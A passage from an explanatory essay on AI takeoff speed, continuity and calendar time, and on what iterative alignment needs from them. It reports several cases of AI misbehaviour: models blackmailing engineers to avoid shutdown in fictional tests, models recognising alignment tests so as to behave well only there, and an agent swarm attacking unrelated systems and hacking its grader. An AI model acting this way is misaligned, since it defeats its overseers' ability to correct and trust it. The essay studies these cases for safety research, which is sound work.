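# Calendar Time, Continuity and Research Cycles: What Iterative Alignment Needs from AI Progress

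## What do "slow", "fast" and "continuous" mean for AI progress?

"Alignment" means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, rather than something else it picked up in training. Iterative alignment means making AI systems safe by finding and fixing faults in existing models, then applying the lessons to the next one. The companies that build the strongest models do much of their safety work this way. They are betting that the fixes will arrive before a model whose faults nobody can undo, and how good that bet is depends on how AI progress unfolds. People who argue about this use the words "slow", "fast" and "continuous", but do not all mean the same things by them.

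### The correction loop

One round of iterative alignment has six steps. A developer trains a model. Someone notices a fault, in testing or after release. Researchers work out what caused it, change the training or the product, and check that the fault is gone. Then they apply the lesson to the next model.

OpenAI went through such a round when its models kept mentioning goblins. It had trained models for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality with reinforcement learning, a method in which a scoring signal rewards some answers over others. The signal happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, according to a summary of OpenAI's account in The Deep Feed (2026), and staff and users noticed a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

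OpenAI diagnosed the problem by checking where goblins were mentioned. Two thirds of all mentions came from the 2.5% of traffic that used the Nerdy personality, nearly 80 times the rate in the rest of the traffic. The habit had also spread beyond that personality. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* explains that a rewarded quirk can spread when a company reuses a model's answers as training material. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Goblin mentions in live use then fell.

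The last step went wrong because, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had a Nerdy personality. The fix came about four months after the first staff reports, soon enough to repair the product but too late to keep the problem out of GPT-5.5.

A surplus of goblins is harmless, but the same loop also has to correct more serious faults. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models from across the industry, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic saw this fault in its Claude 4 models, the first for which it ran a live alignment assessment during training. Testing during training finds faults earlier, so some of the correction can happen before the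 model is released.

### Start, length and gaps

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasting it involves three separate questions, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion. *Timelines* concern when takeoff begins, and are "short" if it begins soon. *Duration* is how long takeoff lasts. *Continuity* concerns whether capability rises through every level or skips some. Progress is continuous if no large gap in capability separates one system from the next, however quickly the systems follow one another.

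A forecast that Tom Davidson published in January 2023, when he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, combines a late onset, a short duration and a smooth path. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model put human-level AI at about 2043. AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, and would be far better than any human professional 1 to 12 months after that. Progress is continuous in the model because AI does a steadily growing share of the research that improves AI. The blog's author, like others, had called this kind of forecast "slow takeoff", but he withdrew the term. He compared the path to the face of Mount Everest, which rises without sudden jumps but is still too steep to ski down safely.

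Some readers in 2023 already thought the 2043 date was too late. But Astral Codex Ten reported that most changes to the model's settings moved the date without changing the shape of the curve, so the predicted shape could be right even if the date is wrong.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, by two writers from outside OpenAI, sets out a case for a different combination, in which takeoff starts early, lasts long and has no gaps. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly everything a person can do with their mind.) The writers note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, usually just says "slow", and they take him to mean "slow and continuous". They also argue that an early start makes a slow, continuous takeoff more likely. If so, the three properties are linked in practice, though each still needs its own name.

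If we ignore when takeoff starts, its duration and continuity give four kinds of curve on a graph of capability over time. We will assume that takeoff covers ten doublings of whatever the graph measures.

- **Smooth and slow** is a long ramp. Capability doubles once a year for ten years, and each new model is a bit better than the last.
- **Smooth and fast** is the same ramp squeezed into ten months. Every level of capability still exists for a while, but each doubling lasts only about four weeks. This is a compressed takeoff.
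- **Jumpy and slow** is a staircase with long treads. Capability hardly moves for five years, rises by five doublings in one release, stays flat for another five years and then does it again. A whole decade goes by, and there is never a system at any of the levels in between.
- **Jumpy and fast** is a flat line that runs into a wall. Somebody has a single key insight, and all ten doublings arrive within days.

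"Slow takeoff" could reasonably describe either smooth progress or jumps separated by plateaus, and the difference matters a lot to anyone trying to learn from one model before building the next.

### Christiano's test and the trouble with "slow"

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs only by how long they last. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, his slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days.

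In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test, which counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An economy growing at 3% a year needs about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Takeoff is fast by this test if growth jumps from ordinary rates to 100% without a four-year period averaging about 19% first.

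A "slow" takeoff can therefore be very quick. If world output doubled over four years and then again over the next year, the whole change would take five years, which is slow by Christiano's test and moderate on Bostrom's scale. A smooth takeoff can also fail to count as slow. If AI improved without any gaps, but so quickly that annual output growth went from 3% to 60% to several hundred percent in successive years, output would double within one year before it had completed a four-year doubling. So the test mixes continuity with duration, and it measures both through the economy, which may respond to AI late or hardly at all.

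Christiano expects weaker AI systems to have already transformed the world by the time very powerful AI arrives, so in his view slow takeoff means that AI has larger effects sooner. He reasons that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the finished one, and that a somewhat worse general AI would have nearly as large an impact. He grants that nuclear weapons are a big exception, and he thinks the best argument against his view is the step from chimpanzees to humans, where a modest change in brains led to an enormous change in abilities. His answer is that evolution was not selecting apes for the ability to do science, whereas developers will select AI systems for usefulness, so useful intermediate versions should appear.

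Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long expected a sudden takeoff, went through this argument in 2021 and disliked its wording as much as its conclusion. He pointed out that people who expect slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from today. The effects come "sooner" only relative to the date when superintelligence is within reach, and the two sides disagree about that date because it depends on how hard one believes intelligence is to build. On the graph he thought correct, the "slow" line starts to rise a little before the "fast" one peaks, and reaches the top after it.

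Astral Codex Ten claims the opposite, that the "slow" curve is higher than the other at every point. Both claims can be right because they make different comparisons. If two worlds face an equally hard research problem, the one where early AI systems help with the research solves it first. But a forecaster who expects a gradual takeoff often also expects that more research remains, and so predicts a later date than one who expects a fast takeoff.

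Yudkowsky also objected to measuring AI progress by economic growth. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everybody, so economists would have no period of spectacular growth to record. He thought that continuity was too easy to satisfy, since an almost critical nuclear reactor existed an hour before the first one went critical. He took the chimpanzee example as evidence that small changes to a mind can have very large results, whatever evolution was selecting for. That last disagreement is about facts, so better definitions would not settle it. But the reactor example shows that "no gaps" means little until somebody says how far apart in time two systems may be and still count as steps.

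In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), the LessWrong writer Raemon objected to calling smooth takeoffs "slow". He had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time, then realised that people were using the term for a smooth takeoff, which might be over sooner. He weakly expected smooth takeoffs to be faster on average, because AI contributes to AI research throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously applies it to that research until near the end. He thought the term had wasted a lot of time on LessWrong and, worse, that policymakers new to the subject would hear "slow" and conclude that they had years to spare.

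He proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", which have more history. "Continuous" and "discontinuous" would also work, but he doubted that people would use such long words. These pairs clear up only one of the three confusions, because they describe gaps in progress but not how long takeoff lasts or when it starts. Raemon's post also mixes up duration and onset when it describes a longer takeoff as "long timelines". A commenter came closer to a full set of terms by suggesting quadrants, with rapid or gradual takeoff on one axis and soon or late onset on the other.

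### Two measures of progress

World output is a poor guide to what a particular model can do, so curves of AI progress often use two other measures.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates time horizons by giving models a large set of tasks that people have also done and scoring each task's difficulty by how long the people took. It published its newest estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

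*Pretraining loss* is how badly a model predicts held-out text after its first training stage, so lower is better. To compute it, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 1.39 for one quarter, and averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

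In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures illustrate a *change of slope* rather than a jump. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A lasting change in rate like this need not leave a gap in the level, though some writers on takeoff also count a sudden change of rate as a discontinuity. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the bend might be an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its set of held-out text is small.

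The same figures also show that how progress looks depends heavily on the measure. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. The models improved a great deal in that time, but nearly all of the gain came from training after pretraining, including the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. Loss does not capture this gain because, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning. Someone tracking only loss would have seen almost no progress and then rapid progress.

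Time horizons are also limited, because they work best on tasks whose results a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful. So progress can be smooth on one measure and jumpy on another, and a fault may track either measure or neither.

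If OpenAI had wanted to get rid of its goblins before GPT-5.5 started training, it could have waited longer, trained a model only a little stronger than the last in the hope that old lessons would still apply, or found the cause faster and so fitted more rounds of correction into each doubling of capability. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring a takeoff by how much useful alignment work people get done during it, instead of by calendar time. On this view, even a transition of a few days might leave people in control if their tools made them productive enough. Calendar time, small steps and quick corrections are different, and a plan that secures one may lose another.

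## What does continuity give to people trying to fix mistakes?

When progress is continuous, a slightly weaker system comes before each dangerous one, and people can make their mistakes on the weaker one. Suppose some future model will be able to hide a flaw in the code it writes so well that no engineer finds it. If progress has no gaps, an earlier model will probably have tried the same thing clumsily, and somebody will have caught it, traced it to something in the model's training and changed the training. If progress skips that earlier model, the first model to try will succeed, and nobody will have had the chance to fix the training beforehand.

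Paul Christiano argues that a somewhat worse AI is easier to build and nearly as useful, which is a reason to expect such systems to arrive before more capable ones. If he is right, people will also use them heavily, and heavy use exposes faults that testing misses.

OpenAI has built its safety strategy on the view that AI progress is continuous. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company wrote that it used to imagine AGI as a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is discontinuous, a developer can only practise for the big moment, so it should treat today's models as more dangerous than they look, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first held back its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. If progress is continuous, a developer makes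 the next system safe by learning from the current one, which means releasing it and watching what happens, so OpenAI concludes that deployment helps safety.

A company that sells access to its models has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and a commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* predicted that outsiders would attribute the whole argument to motivated reasoning. The post gives a better argument for deployment. If one company withholds a strong model, others will probably release something similar a while later. Regulators and the public then see a larger jump in capability than if the first company had released its model.

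### Can anyone choose continuity?

OpenAI also hopes to make progress more continuous by starting early. The same post quotes Sam Altman's reasoning that shorter timelines leave less of an overhang, meaning unused computing power or known methods that could produce a jump once somebody applies them. A developer that uses computing power as it becomes available takes many small steps, while one that waits ten years may take a single enormous one. A moratorium on large training runs has the same drawback, because chips and ideas continue to accumulate while it lasts.

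One commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. He imagined two worlds. In one, the technology itself allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so humanity's odds of survival are 1% if companies hold back and 0% if they accelerate. In the other, overhang matters a great deal and alignment is merely tricky, so acceleration raises the odds from 5% to 50%. Someone who thinks the two worlds are equally likely should prefer acceleration, which gives average odds of 25% rather than 3%. He made up the numbers, and holding back is better for anyone nearly certain of living in the first world. But his example shows that the underlying disagreement is about whether jumps come from the nature of intelligence or from stored-up resources.

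Most technologies improve gradually, because they combine many small inventions and work tolerably well with some of them missing. Guns, for example, began as poor competitors to crossbows and took centuries to become rifles. Powered flight arrived more suddenly, partly because so few people were working on it, whereas a huge industry now works on AI. Nuclear weapons came suddenly because a chain reaction does not happen until every part is in place, so extra effort could not have produced a slightly worse bomb first. People who expect a jump in AI think that general intelligence has a threshold of this kind. Nobody has shown that it does, but looking at systems below the threshold cannot rule it out.

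### Using each model to align the next

Continuity would also let developers use each model to help align its successor. For example, GPT-5 could help align GPT-6. The argument resembles a proof by induction. Today's models can already help with alignment research and are too weak to threaten human survival, so they should be able to help build a model that is a little better at alignment research and still too weak to be a threat. That model would help build the next one, and so on, until the models are good enough to align systems that could be dangerous.

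*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* supports the induction with three claims: building an AI that helps with alignment is much easier than solving alignment, evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it, and the research needs only narrow abilities, so the assistant need not be a general intelligence with plans of its own. The post is by two people with no technical background, who say they understand this part of the argument least.

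A jump in capability breaks a chain of supervision, because the strongest model from before the jump is too weak to judge the first one after it. People who expect jumps therefore tend to look for methods that would get an AI's goals right at the first attempt, while people who expect small steps favour chains of supervision. In principle, a chain can work even if takeoff is very fast, since it depends on how much stronger each model is than its supervisor, not on the date. Some researchers conclude that continuity matters more than calendar time for deciding what kind of alignment research to do.

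The claim about evaluation is probably the weakest part of the argument. Another commenter on the post pointed out that once an AI is smarter than the people testing it, they will have to ask it questions whose answers they do not know. A supervising AI can help only if its own judgement is sound, and people would have to evaluate that too.

Errors can also build up along the chain. Suppose there are ten handovers between today's models and a very powerful one, each with a 1% chance that a serious fault gets through unnoticed. The chance of at least one such fault is then about 10%. If developers split the same progress into a hundred smaller handovers, each five times safer, the total risk rises to about 18%. Smaller steps reduce the total risk only if the risk per handover shrinks faster than the size of the step, which here means each handover must be more than ten times safer.

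Continuity may help people catch mistakes. A supervisor nearly as capable as the system it checks can follow almost everything that system does, and a fault missed at one handover may become obvious at the next. The sum above leaves out these second chances, but they help little if the fault is a tendency to hide from supervisors, because the model that inherits it will also be better at hiding.

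### Smooth averages, sudden abilities

Overall capability can rise smoothly while one particular ability appears very quickly. For example, a cyberattack might require twenty steps in a row and fail if any of them fails. As a model's success rate on each step rises gradually from 80% to 90%, 95% and then 99%, its chance of completing the attack rises from about 1% to 12%, 36% and then 82%.

Defenders of continuity reply that the surprise comes from how testers measure success. Anyone who tracks the success rate of each step sees a gradual climb and can work out when the whole attack will start to succeed. This works if the testers know which steps to track. For an attack nobody has thought of, they have only the overall success rate, and the harm comes from the complete attack.

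OpenAI's loss figures suggest that an overall measure can reveal little about particular abilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which summarises Jakub Pachocki's article, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the model's typical (geometric average) probability for the correct next token rose from about 40% to about 47%. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted new mathematical results from that change. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale.

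Ability can also rise while loss stays flat, as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which gives developers some notice of its general strength but not of its particular abilities.

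Tests can also miss faults that are still there. In a November 2026 note for METR, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor describe using AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test can behave well in it and badly elsewhere. So if a fault appears in one generation but not the next, developers may have fixed it, or the newer model may have recognised the test.

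Continuity helped a little here, because models' ability to recognise tests grew gradually enough for researchers to notice it. But researchers still need tests that newer models cannot recognise, and they don't get those by watching the old ones gradually fail.

Even when faults are visible, AI progress may be too fast for anyone to act on the warning. OpenAI's goblins are a small example. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were close enough in ability for the lesson to carry over, but it still came too late. A chain of AI supervisors might keep up with fast progress, but only if people did not have to do any slow steps.

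### Jumps and bends since 2024

Recent progress has included both jumps, which leave developers no intermediate system to learn from, and shifts to a faster trend, which leave them less time to learn from each system.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first of them in September 2024. Epoch AI puts the pace for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year.

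The scores behind those two lines also include a jump. In early September 2024 the best score was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0. OpenAI released o1-mini, which scored 136.6, later that month and o1, which scored 142.7, in December. Together they raised the record by nearly 13 points in just over three months, a gain that would have taken about two years at the old rate. Each of the next eleven records, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, beat the previous one by 0.3 to 3.2 points. Even the largest of those gains was less than three months' worth of progress at the new rate.

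So a safety team that spent the summer of 2024 studying the strongest public model was poorly prepared for what was on sale by Christmas. After that, teams always had a recent system of similar strength to study, though a stronger one replaced it within weeks or months. The gap may have been smaller inside OpenAI, whose staff could test versions of o1 that outsiders never saw.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of capability, and judged each curve by how well it predicted later scores left out of the fit. On Epoch's own index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as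 well, so the exact pace of progress remains uncertain.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test may have missed a change. But Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may apply mainly to programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A computer can't check judgments about a model's honesty in the same way, so AI may be improving faster at the work that needs supervising than at supervising it.

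The date of a bend is also less certain than a graph makes it look. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024.

The industry's curve may also be a poor guide to any one company's. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break in the trend came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year but a similar one, about twofold, in late 2025. He suspects that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic took up later. Others credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that write its code. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic had more than a year to observe the change in a competitor's models before it happened in its own.

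### Seven times faster, noticed nine months later

OpenAI's pretraining loss is the clearest case of a change of slope. It fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Cotra and Denain fitted this change for METR, using models scored on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own codebase. They left out one further model, which OpenAI has used only internally.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76, where the mathematical breakthroughs began, to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the old rate, but takes less than five months at the new one. Progress would still count as continuous, because a model could exist at every level in between, but safety researchers would have about a seventh of the time they might have planned on.

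They could also have planned on the wrong rate for months without knowing. OpenAI published its figures on 22 November, about nine months after the bend. In nine months at the new rate, loss falls by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. OpenAI's own researchers could watch this happen, but outsiders had to infer it from the models that came out. A bend is hard to recognise early even with the data, because one good model could be a lucky exception or the start of a new trend.

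In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives another explanation of the bend and thinks METR should have treated it as the default. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used the computing power it had accumulated for several larger runs in quick succession. The timing fits, since five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months.

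If that is what happened, the steep part of the curve reflects an overhang being used up, and the curve should become less steep once the overhang is gone. Outsiders would also have had some warning, because a company that cannot use its new chips and methods can improve suddenly once it is able to. But according to overfeed.news, Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche of pretraining advances is conceivable as early as 2027.

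Other measures did not change trend when loss did. METR proposed an explanation on 5 December, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a report on the Swedish technology site Techkoll. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a model with much better pretraining may gain less than expected from reasoning at length. It calls this a hypothesis and gave the note proposing it less review than its usual reports.

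Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* also estimates how much later training adds by itself. Its estimate is that among open-weight reasoning models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rises 52% as fast as the best open models are improving overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best recent candidate for a true jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and made available only to selected organisations. It scored about 161 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, whose scores are not comparable with the public ones because it adds internal benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, scored about 153. Anthropic's models had previously taken about six months to gain that much.

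The gain looks larger if one fits a trend line that bends. If the line bends at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, progress goes from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, which is 1.9 times as fast. If it bends at Opus 4.6, progress goes from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, which is 4.3 times as fast, so more than eight months of progress at the earlier rate happen in two. But there is almost no data after Opus 4.6, so one exceptional model determines that slope. The more cautious estimate is six months of progress in two, which is still a large step for anyone whose safety tests were designed around Opus 4.6.

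Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was 1.0 point above the trend from before Mythos Preview, well within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend. At the trend's rate of 13.6 points a year, Opus 4.7 was less than a month ahead and Mythos Preview about five months ahead. Mythos Preview was reportedly a larger kind of model than the Opus series, which could explain a one-off gain that smaller models did not share.

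The return to trend did not last. On the public index, the Opus series gained 5.7 points between Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 5 in late July, or about 21 points a year. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but cited no decisive evidence. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. A jump alone does not fit the data. The industry's progress in 2024 similarly fit a jump combined with a bend.

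The jump nearly disappears when measured across the whole industry. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, scored 161.7 on the public index. Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model Anthropic offered to everyone, scored 162.5 in June. A government watching the best public models would have seen a step of less than one point. But Anthropic's safety staff, who had to decide in the spring what to do with Mythos Preview, faced a jump of about half a year's progress.

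Anthropic was most worried by the jump in the model's hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and judged that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Those seven months mattered because people who maintain software can patch a flaw without rushing while nobody can exploit it. Anthropic gave them back some of that time by releasing the model first to organisations that could use it to secure their own software. This was much like what OpenAI did with GPT-2, and it meant that Anthropic learned less from how the wider public would have used the model.

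## What does calendar time give that continuity does not?

Software maintainers could use those seven months because writing, testing and installing a patch takes time, however smoothly AI models improve. Continuity means that a weaker system comes before each stronger one, but the stronger one could follow a year later or a week later. For some kinds of safety work a week is too short, even when researchers can see from the weaker system exactly what is wrong.

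### Work that more people cannot speed up

Work takes serial time when its steps have to follow one another, however many people take part. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks alignment needs a great deal of it. His *A note about differential technological development* gives a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, and adding people does not speed up any of them. Forty people could finish in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the short ones, and 4,000 people would take just as long.

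Soares was arguing against researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying that their work helps alignment even more. Suppose AGI is 26 years away, which lets alignment research finish with a year to spare. If somebody completes all 900 years of divisible work but in doing so brings AGI forward by two years, the long pieces will still be unfinished when AGI arrives.

Soares invented the numbers, but his reasons for expecting long pieces of work that can't be divided come from the history of science. Many people can study the behavior of today's models at the same time, but finding the right concepts for thinking about minds may be harder to divide. He thinks that technical fields often form around slightly wrong ideas, until a new generation learns the tools without being attached to the ideas and sees a better approach. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will not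 be enough, however much money and talent the problem attracts by then.

Law and politics need serial time too. A legislature cannot debate a bill until somebody has drafted it, and a court cannot rule until somebody has brought a case. In a compressed takeoff with ten doublings in ten months, a legislature that needs a year to pass a law would start work when the first model came out and finish after the last, even if there had been a system at every level of capability along the way.

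In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He writes that AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the big AI companies.

AI systems may come to do much of the research themselves, and they work faster than people. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, puts a lot of hope in this. But he adds that even if AIs do all the alignment work, it still matters how much time they have at each stage before developers build the next system.

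### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

Soares also doubts that talented researchers speed one another up. He says researchers "stack" if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. He thinks the people able to lead a line of alignment research don't stack, because each one who arrives starts a new line. Paul Christiano's programme doesn't speed up Yudkowsky's, and adding John Wentworth, another alignment theorist, speeds up neither. Good assistants might double one leader's pace. Soares has tried to get several leaders to work in the same direction and failed, though he allows that others might succeed. He doesn't think anyone is at fault, because there are many possible approaches, few people have a promising intuition about any of them, and two such people rarely have the same one.

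He illustrates the consequence with another toy model, in which every leader's approach would work, but only after 30 years of study. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first leader began, whether there are five leaders or five hundred.

This depends on every path being equally long. Suppose instead that each approach has the same chance of succeeding in any given year, and that the average wait is 30 years. The expected wait for the first success among *n* independent researchers is then 30/*n* years, so ten of them can expect a solution in three years. Perfect stacking would give the same result, but here the researchers don't help each other.

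Real research probably lies in between, because nobody solves a hard problem in the first week of studying it. If every approach takes at least ten years, plus a further wait that averages 20, one researcher can expect to need 30 years, ten can expect the first success after 12, and a hundred after 10.2. The first nine newcomers save 18 years and the next ninety save less than two. So Soares's conclusion holds in a weaker form. Extra people help a lot at first and then hardly at all, and how much they help depends on the minimum time, which nobody knows for alignment.

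Some approaches will also fail. If each has a 10% chance of working, ten researchers on separate approaches have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and thirty have a 96% chance. Spreading researchers across approaches is then a sensible way to search, even if it doesn't bring the date forward.

Combining results could shorten the minimum itself. If two people can each do half of a 30-year path independently, they will finish in 15 years, but if the second half depends on the first, they will still need 30. Engineering is often like the first case. A commenter on Soares's note observed that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers divide work well, as the speed of technical progress in wartime shows. Someone replied that a great many engineers could work in parallel once the field knew how to do alignment even in principle, but that it was nowhere near that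 point.

Another commenter questioned whether alignment needs a full theory. A "craft" of methods that work on current systems might be enough if aligned AIs helped to extend it to each new generation before that generation arrived. Iterative alignment relies on this being true. OpenAI got rid of its goblins without a theory of minds, but its models weren't trying to hide them, so we can learn little from the episode about the faults that worry Soares.

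Capabilities research may run into serial limits as well. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what happens if research is hard to split among ever more workers, human or artificial. Automating AI research might then lead to explosive growth later than it otherwise would, or it might speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Either way, alignment researchers would regain some calendar time. For Soares's side, the danger is that alignment may need new concepts while capabilities need only larger versions of known methods.

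### What would researchers do with the time?

Extra years may teach little if there is nothing instructive to study. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the pause an open letter called for in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares looking for alignment problems in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are full of lessons about how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise, so an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

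Amodei changed his mind partly because AI has been speeding up AI research since about the summer of 2026, and partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. The swarm also tried to hack the program that graded it. He wants developers to slow down without halting training, so that they keep getting new models to learn from.

He is probably right about experiments. Nobody could have found blackmail, or a habit of recognising alignment tests, in a model too weak for either. An older example comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, where there was little to interpret below a certain level of capability. A commenter on Soares's note pointed out that people can't make sense of the features inside small image networks trained on handwritten digits, but can mostly make sense of those in deeper networks trained on a large set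 of photographs.

Theoretical work depends less on strong models. In 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* described an AI that behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong, years before researchers could test a model for anything of the kind. In Soares's arithmetic, a year in 2023 counts for as much as a year in 2026, because long research projects take the same number of years whatever models exist. So theoretical work is an answer to Amodei's question about what anyone would have done with the time in 2023. He shows only that work that needs strong models would have gained little.

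The same arithmetic weakens his hopes about the present. One or two more years help serial research only if it would otherwise finish a year or two late, and not if it would finish ten years late. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, thinks we are in something like the second situation. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, his December response to the second part of Amodei's essay, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not think anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AIs speeding up the research.

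The record since 2023 supports Amodei's view of where useful lessons come from, since developers learned about the faults described so far by watching capable models. But no finding yet shows whether such lessons will add up to a method that works on systems smarter than their supervisors.

### Months before takeoff and months during it

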